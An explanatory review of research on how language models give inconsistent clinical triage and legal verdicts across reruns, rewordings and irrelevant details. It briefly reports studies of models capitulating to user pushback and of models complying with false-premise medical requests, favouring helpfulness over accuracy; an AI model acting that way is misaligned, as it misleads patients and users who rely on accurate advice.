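# Prompt and framing inconsistency of language models in clinical and legal decisions

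## What inconsistency means and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them clinical and legal questions, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor or which side should win a dispute. A model is inconsistent when it gives different decisions on cases that are, for the purpose at hand, the same. The decision can change because of new wording, a new answer format or a detail that should not matter. Sometimes it changes even when the text is identical.

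The wider question is how far armed forces can rely on the judgment of language models. Medicine and law are the places to look first, because both fields have written cases, reference standards for checking answers, and records of what human professionals decided.

### From prompt to decision

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including the instructions, the facts of the case and the required answer format. The model breaks this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces a recommendation or verdict one token at a time, so an early choice affects everything after it.

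Randomness enters when the software picks a token, and a setting called temperature controls how much there is. Suppose a model gives "emergency" a probability of 55% and "urgent" 45%. At a temperature of 1, repeated runs will split roughly in that proportion. At zero, the software always picks the more likely token, so every run should end in "emergency". In practice, some variation remains even at zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute this to causes such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on shared servers. They could not set the temperature at all for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

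Researchers can also avoid random sampling by reading a model's answer probabilities directly. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice medical questions to 16 openly available models and took the most probable of the five answer letters as each model's answer. Any change in the answer must then come from a change in the prompt. However, this differs from what a patient usually sees, which is free text from a single run.

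### Inconsistency and plain error

A model shows run-to-run instability when it gives different answers to exactly the same prompt. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measure the opposite, stability, as the share of runs that give the most common answer. If a model favours one party in 14 of 20 runs and the other party in 6, its stability is 70%. With only two possible answers, stability cannot fall below 50%.

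Wording sensitivity means that a model's answer changes when the same facts or question are phrased differently, for example with "heart attack" instead of "myocardial infarction". Format sensitivity means that its decision changes when only the required form of the answer changes, for example from free text to a single letter.

A model's answer can also change because of an irrelevant detail, a fact that should not affect the decision under clinical guidelines or the law. Many of the details researchers test are demographic cues, which state or imply a person's race, sex, income, housing, sexual orientation or similar. Others are remarks by third parties. If a case mentions that the patient's brother thinks the pain is nothing, and the model then recommends less urgent care, the likely fault is anchoring, in which the answer moves toward a judgment mentioned earlier in the case.

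An answer is wrong when it differs from the reference standard, which is the answer that experts, guidelines or a court have settled on. If a standard exists, one run is enough to find an error. Inconsistency is found by comparing the answers from at least two runs, which requires no standard. If a question has only one right answer and the model gives two different ones, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

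A model can be consistently wrong, so a test that checks only for consistency can miss errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on vignettes, which are short written cases made for testing. One vignette described a 36-year-old with asthma who had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. Physicians had classed this case as an emergency. The researchers wrote 16 versions of it that varied the patient's race and sex, the remarks of family or friends, and obstacles to getting care. The tool recommended something less urgent than emergency care in 15 of them.

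Overall accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* reports an earlier test in which ChatGPT sorted 150 invented messages from kidney patients by urgency, twice. It sorted 140 correctly each time. But the number of correctly sorted non-urgent messages fell from 49 to 46, while the number of correctly sorted emergencies rose from 46 to 49, so at least six messages must have received different answers. Average accuracy does not show these changes, but they can affect patients because a user gets a single output at a particular moment, as Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*.

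Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy. They run each task five times and score its consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, and consistency of outcome stayed low. The tasks were web research and customer service, so the results do not carry over directly to clinics or courts.

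Measures that combine correctness with consistency can make a weak model look steadier than it is. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, Alkaeed and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered only 29% correctly, and that on 15% of the questions at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. A larger medical model, Qwen3-8B-Biomedical, answered 72% correctly, but 37% of the questions were unstable in this sense. Part of the gap in stability arises because this measure counts a model as stable when it moves from one wrong answer to another. The gap is smaller on a simpler measure, the average share of rewordings that changed the chosen letter, which was 11% for the small model and about 15% for the larger one.

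### Triage levels

Many of the decisions in the clinical studies are triage decisions, which sort patients by how urgently they need care. Hospitals often use five levels. In the Manchester Triage System, common in Europe, level 1 patients need a doctor at once and level 5 patients can wait up to four hours. The Emergency Severity Index, used in the United States, also runs from I, the most urgent, to V.

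Chatbot tests tend to use plainer scales. Ramaswamy and colleagues use four levels: monitor at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), and go to the emergency department (D). Xiao and colleagues use five, from immediate emergency care down to home monitoring.

Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the reference standard calls for, and over-triage means recommending more. Under-triage can delay urgent treatment. Over-triage does harm less directly. *Risk of mortality and cardiopulmonary arrest in critical patients* explains that it draws time and resources away from people who are sicker.

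Experts do not always agree on one level, and the better studies allow for this. Ramaswamy and colleagues had three physicians independently rate every vignette using clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes were "clear" cases with one correct level, and half were "edge" cases in which two adjacent levels were both reasonable. If a model answers C one time and D another on an edge case where both are reasonable, neither answer is an error, but two patients with identical symptoms get different advice.

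Human triage is also an imperfect benchmark. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* covers 5.3 million emergency department visits and reports that 32.2% were mistriaged, with 3.3% under-triaged and 28.9% over-triaged. This rate measures error under the study's own definitions, not how often the same nurse would assign the same patient a different level on another day.

### Counterfactual pairs and the flip rate

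Most of the research relies on one test, in which researchers change a case in a way that should not affect the decision and check whether the decision stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces it to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, who wanted a way to test programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. For example, a tester can check that a program for squaring numbers returns the same result for 7,919 and −7,919 without knowing what the square is.

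For a language model, the tester writes two versions of one case that differ in a single chosen feature, a counterfactual pair, and submits both. No expert has to label the right answer, which is why such studies can run to thousands of cases. The usual summary is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision differs between the two versions. In the notation of Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, slightly simplified, it is

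$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')\right]$$

where *N* is the number of cases, *f*(*x*) is the model's decision on version *x*, and *x*′ is the changed version. The bracketed term counts 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match.

The flip rate doesn't show which way answers change. In an invented example, a researcher runs 1,000 cases, each with and without some irrelevant detail. With the detail, 60 cases flip to more urgent care and 60 to less urgent care. The flip rate is 120/1,000, or 12%, and the net shift is (60 − 60)/1,000, or zero. If all 120 cases had flipped toward less urgent care, the flip rate would still be 12%, but the net shift would be 12 points, all against the same group of patients. This second pattern is bias, which means that answers change mostly in one direction for one group or framing.

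In *LLMs on Trial*, a study of Chinese criminal judgments, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) measure inconsistency and bias separately. For inconsistency, they change one fact in a judgment, such as the defendant's sex, and measure how often the model's proposed sentence changes. For bias, they use a regression to test whether the sentence moves in a consistent direction. They also measure unequal error, meaning whether the model is less accurate for one group than for another. A model can be biased without unequal error. Suppose the courts gave both men and women 150 months, and a model proposes 100 for men and 200 for women. The model is biased against women, but its proposals are off by 50 months for both groups.

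A flip can also be an improvement. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of what models do when a user pushes back, Huang and Zhang (2026) object that one flip rate "counts a correction and a capitulation alike".

### What a flip rate must be compared with

Some of the 12% in the example may be unrelated to the added detail. Suppose the researcher submits the identical prompt twice and 8% of the decisions differ. This 8% is the rerun baseline, so the researcher can attribute only the remaining 4 percentage points to the added detail. That is 40 of the thousand cases, though the researcher cannot tell from the subtraction which 40.

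Correcting for baseline flips can eliminate an apparent effect. Basu and Chakraborty swapped names, credentials and framings in vignettes from ten fields, including health care and criminal justice, and found overall flip rates between 1.1% and 7.7% for 11 models, with GPT-5.2 at 3.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.3%. Their baseline, from control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, was about 5%. Five of the 11 models fall below that baseline, and five more are no more than one percentage point above it.

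However, a single noise baseline for all models is crude, since a model that flips in 1.1% of cases can hardly have a noise rate of 5%. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a study of models that label text as safe or unsafe, has a better design. It measures each model's own noise by running every item six times with identical input and comparing the 15 possible pairs of answers, then reports only the flips above that rate.

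Even this may not be enough, because an edit that changes a fact also changes the wording, and the wording alone can change the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1%. The difference between the two rates is well within chance.

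They then re-examined an earlier study in which changes of gender and writing style had seemed to affect triage advice. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than reruns of the same prompt. Twelve of those 14 effects disappeared when the edits were compared with paraphrases that changed about as much of the text. Matching the amount of change matters because, on one triage question, a paraphrase that altered 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of answers, and one that altered 60% flipped 14%.

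The method can detect large effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. But the triage experiment used only 100 vignettes and two older Llama models, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the medical meaning, so a real effect has to be larger to be detected. A null result under these conditions means that the experiment could not distinguish the effect of gender from the effect of rewording, and gender may still have an effect.

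Flip rates can hide bias as well as exaggerate it. If the probability of "yes" drops from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes" and no flip occurs. Yang and colleagues found this outside medicine when they asked models whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to take an evenly balanced case from 50% to 38%. Few cases were evenly balanced, so for one model the flip rate exceeded the paraphrase baseline by only 0.7 percentage points.

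### What makes a detail irrelevant

All of these tests assume that the change should not matter, and researchers have to judge whether that is true. Age and sex are often relevant to a diagnosis, so the triage study that Yang and colleagues re-examined left out questions about conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer before swapping genders. In most criminal cases, the defendant's occupation should not change the sentence. But a charge of taking bribes may depend on the post the defendant held, so Hu and colleagues removed such cases from their test of occupation.

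Rewording a prompt can also change its meaning, so a different answer may be justified. Alkaeed and colleagues warn that software for scoring sentence similarity can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close. They generated 2,000 rewordings and used automatic checks to keep only those where each version implied the other. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the remaining rewordings and kept 1,761. Studies that skip such steps will count some sensible changes of answer as faults. Terragni and colleagues checked 937 apparent failures by hand, from tests on ordinary language tasks, and judged only about 62% of them genuine.

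Whether a detail is irrelevant is sometimes disputable, even when the prompts are clearly worded. Basu and Chakraborty treat the source of a claim as irrelevant, so they hold that a model should give the same investment advice whether the analysis comes from a leading bank's top analyst or from an amateur's blog. In finance, swapping the source flipped 22.6% of decisions, the highest figure in their study. But many human investors would also give the bank's analyst more weight, and some of them would be right to do so.

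## Tests that repeat the same question

Repeating an identical prompt avoids any dispute about whether a changed detail was relevant. If the model's answers differ, the cause must be the model or the machines that run it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme ran the fullest legal experiment of this kind, using questions on which judges had already disagreed.

### Twenty answers to each of 500 appeals

The decisions came from the US federal Courts of Appeals, which sit one level below the Supreme Court and usually hear cases in panels of three judges. The researchers kept only decisions in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, since the models under test had almost certainly seen the published opinions in training. The researchers instructed o1 to make both sides' arguments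 equally strong and not to hint at who had won.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 then answered every question 20 times, with the temperature at zero and the other available settings chosen to limit randomness. In each run, the model reasoned step by step and then named the winner in response to a second request. Claude named different winners across its 20 runs on 53 of the 500 questions (10.6%), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini on 252 (50.4%). For both GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of these unstable questions had only a few runs that differed from the majority.

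Some questions did split a model's answers almost evenly. One concerned a Colorado law that closed certain criminal records to anyone who wanted them for direct advertising. GPT-4o gave its more common answer in 12 of 20 runs and Claude in 11, while Gemini split 10 to 10. The result depended on whether the restriction went further than necessary, which lawyers can argue either way. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments or interests.

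The models' accuracy in picking the side that had won in court was also close to chance. GPT-4o agreed with the court in 53.9% of runs, Claude in 52.9% and Gemini in 46.4%. The models agreed with one another much more often, in 70% to 79% of comparisons, perhaps because the summaries favored one side or because the models had similar training.

A smaller test covered o1, whose temperature was fixed at 1. It gave both answers on 14 of 50 questions, or 28%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. o1 was probably steadier than GPT-4o despite the higher temperature. A model can word its reasoning differently in every run and still reach the same answer.

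These percentages should not be applied to legal questions in general, because the set has no easy questions for comparison and the instruction to balance the arguments may have made some cases look closer than they were in court.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee one answer

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not inspect the companies' servers, but engineers have since traced the mechanism on openly available models. It starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

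A model's probability for each token depends on many such additions. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Chips divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can produce slightly different probabilities at different times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changing batch sizes as the main cause of this variation. It rejects a common explanation, that parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating a multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave identical results.

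Answers can vary even when a server has no other users. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests sent one at a time. Servers often store their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it. This changes how many tokens they process at once, and therefore the arithmetic.

These tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have". The software picked a different word each time, and the rest of the answer continued from that word.

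Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless, but in a legal analysis the responses could diverge at the sentence that says whether a restriction was necessary.

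Longer answers give this variation more chances to arise. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. The standard deviation was below 2 points for the two models that did not write out long reasoning. More precise arithmetic removed the variation for all four models on this set.

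Engineers can also force the sums into a fixed order. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Whoever runs the server usually decides whether to fix the order. Hydari and Iqbal's *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a customer of a managed service may be able to fix the random draws with a "seed" number, but this usually does not fix the underlying arithmetic. Systems that add stored memories or search results may not send the model the same prompt twice.

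### How many repeats are enough

A test with few repeats misses rare answers. Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives the rarer one with probability *p* in each run. The chance of seeing both answers in *n* independent runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n-p^n$$

If a model has a 5% chance of giving its rarer answer on each run, that answer will appear at least once in 20 runs about 64% of the time. The table gives this chance for several numbers of runs.

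| Chance of the rarer answer in one run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 32% | 48% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |

The 10.6% for Claude 3.5 is therefore a minimum, since some questions that looked stable would probably have produced a second answer with more runs. A 95% chance of seeing an answer that appears 5% of the time requires 59 runs. Runs sent within a few minutes of each other may also share similar server conditions, which would make them not fully independent and less likely to produce a second answer than the formula predicts.

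Many medical studies use only two runs. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, ChatGPT answered 16 patient questions twice, four days apart, and 14 answers received the same accuracy rating both times. This is weak evidence of stability, because an answer that a model gives 5% of the time would be absent from both runs nine times out of ten. Waiting longer between runs can mix run-to-run instability with differences between model versions. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, three chatbots each changed their answers on four to seven of 12 cases over about a year, but the companies had updated the chatbots in the meantime.

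### Repeated legal questions on newer models

Newer models have replaced all four that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the 500 questions on 2026 models. An article in the National Law Review describes repeated legal tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and concludes that lawyers cannot assume consistency. More recent evidence comes from other tasks.

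In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled legal documents repeatedly. It changed 6 of 90 labels between identical runs under one set of conditions and 9 of 90 under another. It gave 25 of 30 items the same label in all 12 responses, some of which came from runs with a different workload or question order. Four of those 25 labels were wrong.

Models' answers seem to vary more on open-ended legal work. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model twice listed the legal issues in each of 50 tax judgments. It found 78 issues in one run and 83 in the other, and 63 appeared in both. On a measure of overlap where 100% means identical lists, the two runs scored 78%, while two human experts scored 88%. The gap was wider for the legal sources cited under each issue, where the model's runs scored 73% and the experts scored 97%.

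Stability can be fairly high when the model only has to choose an answer. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked eight models three times per item whether a reply to an online post was persuasive. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment all three times on 89.8% of items, compared with 58.5% for MiniMax-M2.5, the least stable model. GPT-5 also reached identical outcomes across repeated runs of an experiment first given to judges (described in a later section). Stability therefore depends heavily on the model and task, and the 2024 figures are a poor estimate for current systems.

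### Repeated triage

Medical tests have found instability even where the model had a simple rule to follow. In disaster triage, a flowchart called START sorts casualties into red for immediate treatment, yellow for delayed treatment, green for walking wounded and black for those responders do not expect to save. In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 apply START to 391 simulated patients, testing each patient ten times with each of nine prompts.

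All ten answers matched in only 49.3% of the 3,519 combinations. Most of the rest varied by one category, but in 99 combinations GPT-4 put the same patient in both the red and black categories. Repeating a prompt accounted for about 14% of the total variation in answers, compared with about 4% for switching between prompts. These tests date from September 2023 and used a model that is now old, but they show why a study of rewording also needs to measure how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

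Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, studied the problem in 22 OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2. They gave each model 45 real cases from people who had asked for advice online, ten times per case, and asked it to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. They left the temperature at its default of 1, so their results include deliberate randomness as well as the server effects.

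They found no clear trend in consistency over time. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5 of the 45 cases received correct advice in some runs and incorrect advice in others. With o4-mini-high, a later reasoning model, 20 did. Agreement between runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.65 for GPT-5 with reasoning, 0.85 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and 0.93 for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

Consistent advice was not always correct. The four most consistent models were GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and the non-reasoning settings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. On the 13 cases where staying at home was the right advice, they recommended it in at most 5% of runs. o4-mini-high did so in 48% of runs, the best result of any model, but its advice often changed when the question was repeated.

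Instability on emergencies is more dangerous. The set contained only two emergency cases, and every model except GPT-5 recognised both in all runs. GPT-5 recommended emergency care in 18 of 20 runs without reasoning and 17 of 20 with it. Asking each question only once could easily have given GPT-5 a perfect score, although two cases are too few to estimate how often it would miss emergencies in real patients.

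### Close cases

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare unstable models to James Shull, a judge whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed for settling a custody dispute with a coin toss. The comparison is a little harsh, because the appeals judges had also split, and a model that favours one side in 55% of runs may fairly reflect how balanced the arguments are. Individual judges are not perfectly consistent either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that, when deciding whether to release defendants on a personal bond, most judges treated similar cases the same way 60% to 80% of the time. The cases were not identical, however, so some of the different decisions may have had good reasons.

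Some evidence suggests that when a model's answer changes between runs, the case tends to be a close one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a test in which Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of options, judged whether written answers met marking criteria. About 3% of its verdicts on one set changed over five runs, and every change occurred where its average probability was between 40% and 60%.

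*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether models comparing two answers reversed their choice when the order of the answers was swapped. All 23 of GPT-6's reversals came when its confidence was below 90%. But 64% of Gemini 3 Flash's reversals and 70% of Qwen3.5's came at 90% or above, so a user could not have relied on those models' confidence to spot an unstable answer.

The legal results are also mixed on whether models waver because a case is close. The correlations between the three models' stability were only 0.12 to 0.18, whereas the models should waver on the same questions if closeness were the main cause. Still, all three were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance, so the questions themselves played some part. The true link with difficulty could be stronger, since the set contained only hard cases and differences in difficulty were therefore small. The disaster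 triage results are harder to explain by difficulty, because two specialists independently agreed on 88% of the patients, and a casualty who is tagged red in one run and black in the next is rarely a borderline case.

Even when a model's answers vary because the case is close, a user who asks once gets one well-argued analysis and cannot tell whether another run would have favoured the other side. An appeals court, by contrast, publishes any dissent along with its decision, so readers know that the judges disagreed. Asking the chatbot several times would reveal whether its answers conflict, whether or not the user then takes the majority answer.

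Forcing the model to give the same answer every time would remove the warning without making the case any clearer. If a model puts one party at 51% and the other at 49%, always choosing the first looks stable, but a small change of wording could reverse the order and flip every answer. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that models used to grade text can become more consistent across repeated calls while becoming more dependent on how the prompt is worded.

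## Tests that reword patient messages and medical notes

Patients with the same symptoms rarely describe them in the same words, and some write in capitals or make spelling mistakes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences change a model's advice more often than rerunning the same message does.

### Nine changes to a patient's message

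The researchers started with 61 computer-written cancer cases, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. Simple software made five of the nine changes. It turned full stops into exclamation marks, put the text in capitals, put it in lower case, inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, or added spaces and line breaks at 1.5% of positions. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, made the other four. It swapped the patient's gender, removed signs of gender, added uncertain phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", or added dramatic phrases such as "Oh god" and "really".

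GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and a medical model called Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times in free text, at a temperature of 0.7. Llama-3-8B then labeled whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test, referral or other resource. For most cases, the researchers could also compare the advice with clinicians' answers.

The paper reports each result as an increase over the rerun baseline. The table gives these increases in percentage points for advice about managing at home.

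| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Advice changed to managing at home | Changed to managing at home when clinicians advised more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
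| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

All nine edits changed this advice more often than a rerun did. The increases for the other two questions were smaller, usually below 3 points.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home, but those figures count changes in both directions. If the rate of all changes and the rate of changes toward managing at home are both shares of all cases, as the paper's definitions indicate, subtracting the second from the first gives the rate of changes toward more care. With dramatic language, about 6.5 points went toward managing at home and 6.4 toward more care, so the two nearly cancelled out. Typos and uncertain language moved more answers toward care than toward home.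 Lower case gives the clearest sign of bias toward managing at home, with 5.2 points in that direction and 0.8 in the other.

Gourabathina and colleagues caution that a given edit will not reliably shift the advice in one direction, and they found no change in its overall accuracy.

### Noise, rewording and real information

The researchers repeated the test at temperature zero, but the paper's text and table contradict each other on the result. In the text, they assume that reruns never differ and report that the edits changed 24% of recommendations on average, but the table lists 24% as the rate for the unchanged messages. Every edit had a large effect if the text is right, but if the table is right, typos, white space, capitals and lower case each added less than one percentage point, while swapping the gender added 8.5 points on managing at home.

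The main results also lack a paraphrase comparison. When Yang and colleagues used one, most effects of similar edits disappeared, so rewording alone may explain part of the effect of the dramatic and uncertain versions. This objection is weaker for the changes to capitals and white space, which keep the same words.

Noise is a poor explanation for the paper's results on diagnosis, because random variation should not lower average accuracy. In a separate test with 1,333 cases, mostly from medical examinations, seven of the edits each lowered diagnostic accuracy by between 5 and 9 points. The average drop was almost the same for written vignettes (7.5 points) and for conversations with several questions (7.6), although the paper concludes that conversation makes the problem worse.

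Some of the edits could carry clinical information. Capitals and extra spaces do not, but a patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" gives weaker evidence of a rash than one who is sure, and a doctor might reasonably ask more questions.

### Errors for women

With white space added, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. MIT News reports this figure for altered messages in general, but the paper gives it only for white space. With most edits, the models changed their advice on seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly advised women against a visit. Their advice on managing at home often changed more for men, but they wrongly told more women to stay at home.

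These comparisons are weaker evidence of bias than counterfactual pairs, because the women and men were different patients with different complaints. The women could have had more borderline cases, where any edit is more likely to change the answer.

The researchers also removed all signs of gender and asked each model to guess it. No model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time, yet similar gaps appeared between patients the models guessed were women and those they guessed were men. The guesses may partly reflect how serious a case looked. In the cancer set, GPT-4 never advised urgent action for a patient it had guessed was female.

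### Medical students and newer models

In a follow-up study, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 36 medical students and four models cases edited for gender and style. The models were again GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a version of Palmyra-Med. The researchers concluded that the models were more sensitive to these edits than the students were.

That conclusion relies on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to the other. A model that always recommends care is perfectly consistent but scores zero, because its answers have no variation to predict. The models in this study almost never recommended managing at home, so they would probably have scored low on that question even if their answers were consistent.

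The students reacted more than the models when GPT-4 rewrote a case as a doctor-patient conversation and then summarised it. They recommended managing at home over 30% more often than for the original vignettes, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms, in which case the students were responding to a loss of information.

Later models still respond to wording, but the effect can be small after accounting for variation between reruns. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received summaries of clinical trials and answered paired questions, such as whether a treatment works and whether it does not. Another model then recorded each answer's conclusion about the treatment's effect.

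The conclusions matched in 72.0% of pairs of differently framed questions, and in 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. Framing therefore accounts for about 4 points of the 28% of pairs that disagreed, and run-to-run instability accounts for most of the rest. All eight models were less consistent across framings than across reruns, and disagreement grew in longer conversations in which the user kept pressing one view. However, the two questions in some pairs require different evidence, as when one is about studies showing harm and the other is about studies showing benefit.

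### Stigmatizing language in medical notes

Medical notes can include a clinician's judgment of the patient as well as the facts. For *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about four patients, one each with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences in each note with stigmatizing versions. Seven cast doubt on the patient, seven blamed the patient, and seven were insulting or drew on stereotypes. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". They did not change the vital signs or laboratory results.

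Each model then chose one of four treatments. For the patient with obesity and knee pain, the choices were to continue the current plan, order an MRI scan, refer the patient to a surgeon, or order the scan and make the referral. The least active choice scored 0, the two middle choices scored 50, and the most active scored 100. The researchers varied the patient's name, age, gender and race to make 128 versions of each note, and compared the neutral text with 14 stigmatizing ones. This produced 1,920 prompts per model for each condition.

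The nine models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5. All of them shifted toward less intensive treatment, Qwen and DeepSeek the most and GLM the least, although some stayed fairly stable for particular conditions. A single stigmatizing phrase produced a statistically significant shift, and the effect grew with four phrases and again with seven. Phrases that cast doubt had the largest effect on treatment. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition, perhaps because no laboratory test can confirm the patient's pain.

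The researchers ran the models at temperature zero with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it in the most affected model for each condition. The study has no paraphrase baseline, but ordinary rewording would be unlikely to push nine models in the same direction.

The paired notes differ in more than tone, although Huang and colleagues attribute the whole effect to subjective framing. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". In the stigmatizing note, he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", which could reasonably affect how a doctor prescribes opioids. The neutral cirrhosis note attributes missed medication to difficulty reaching the pharmacy, whereas the other puts "trouble" in quotation marks and calls the patient noncompliant. A doctor deciding on a transplant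 referral might want to know which description is accurate. Changing "reports" to "claims" adds no symptom or test result, but it signals that the writer doubts the patient.

The scale also gives higher scores to more treatment without establishing that more treatment is right. In the sickle cell case, the top score goes to the highest dose of a strong opioid, and in the knee case, to a scan plus a surgical referral. The study therefore shows a consistent shift in treatment, but not how often the shift was a medical error. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which physicians who read stigmatizing notes also treated patients less aggressively.

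### Requests with a false premise

A user's request can also contain a factual mistake. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models to write letters persuading people to switch from one drug to another, although both names referred to the same drug. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* gives the example of a note that warns of new side effects from Tylenol and recommends acetaminophen, Tylenol's active ingredient.

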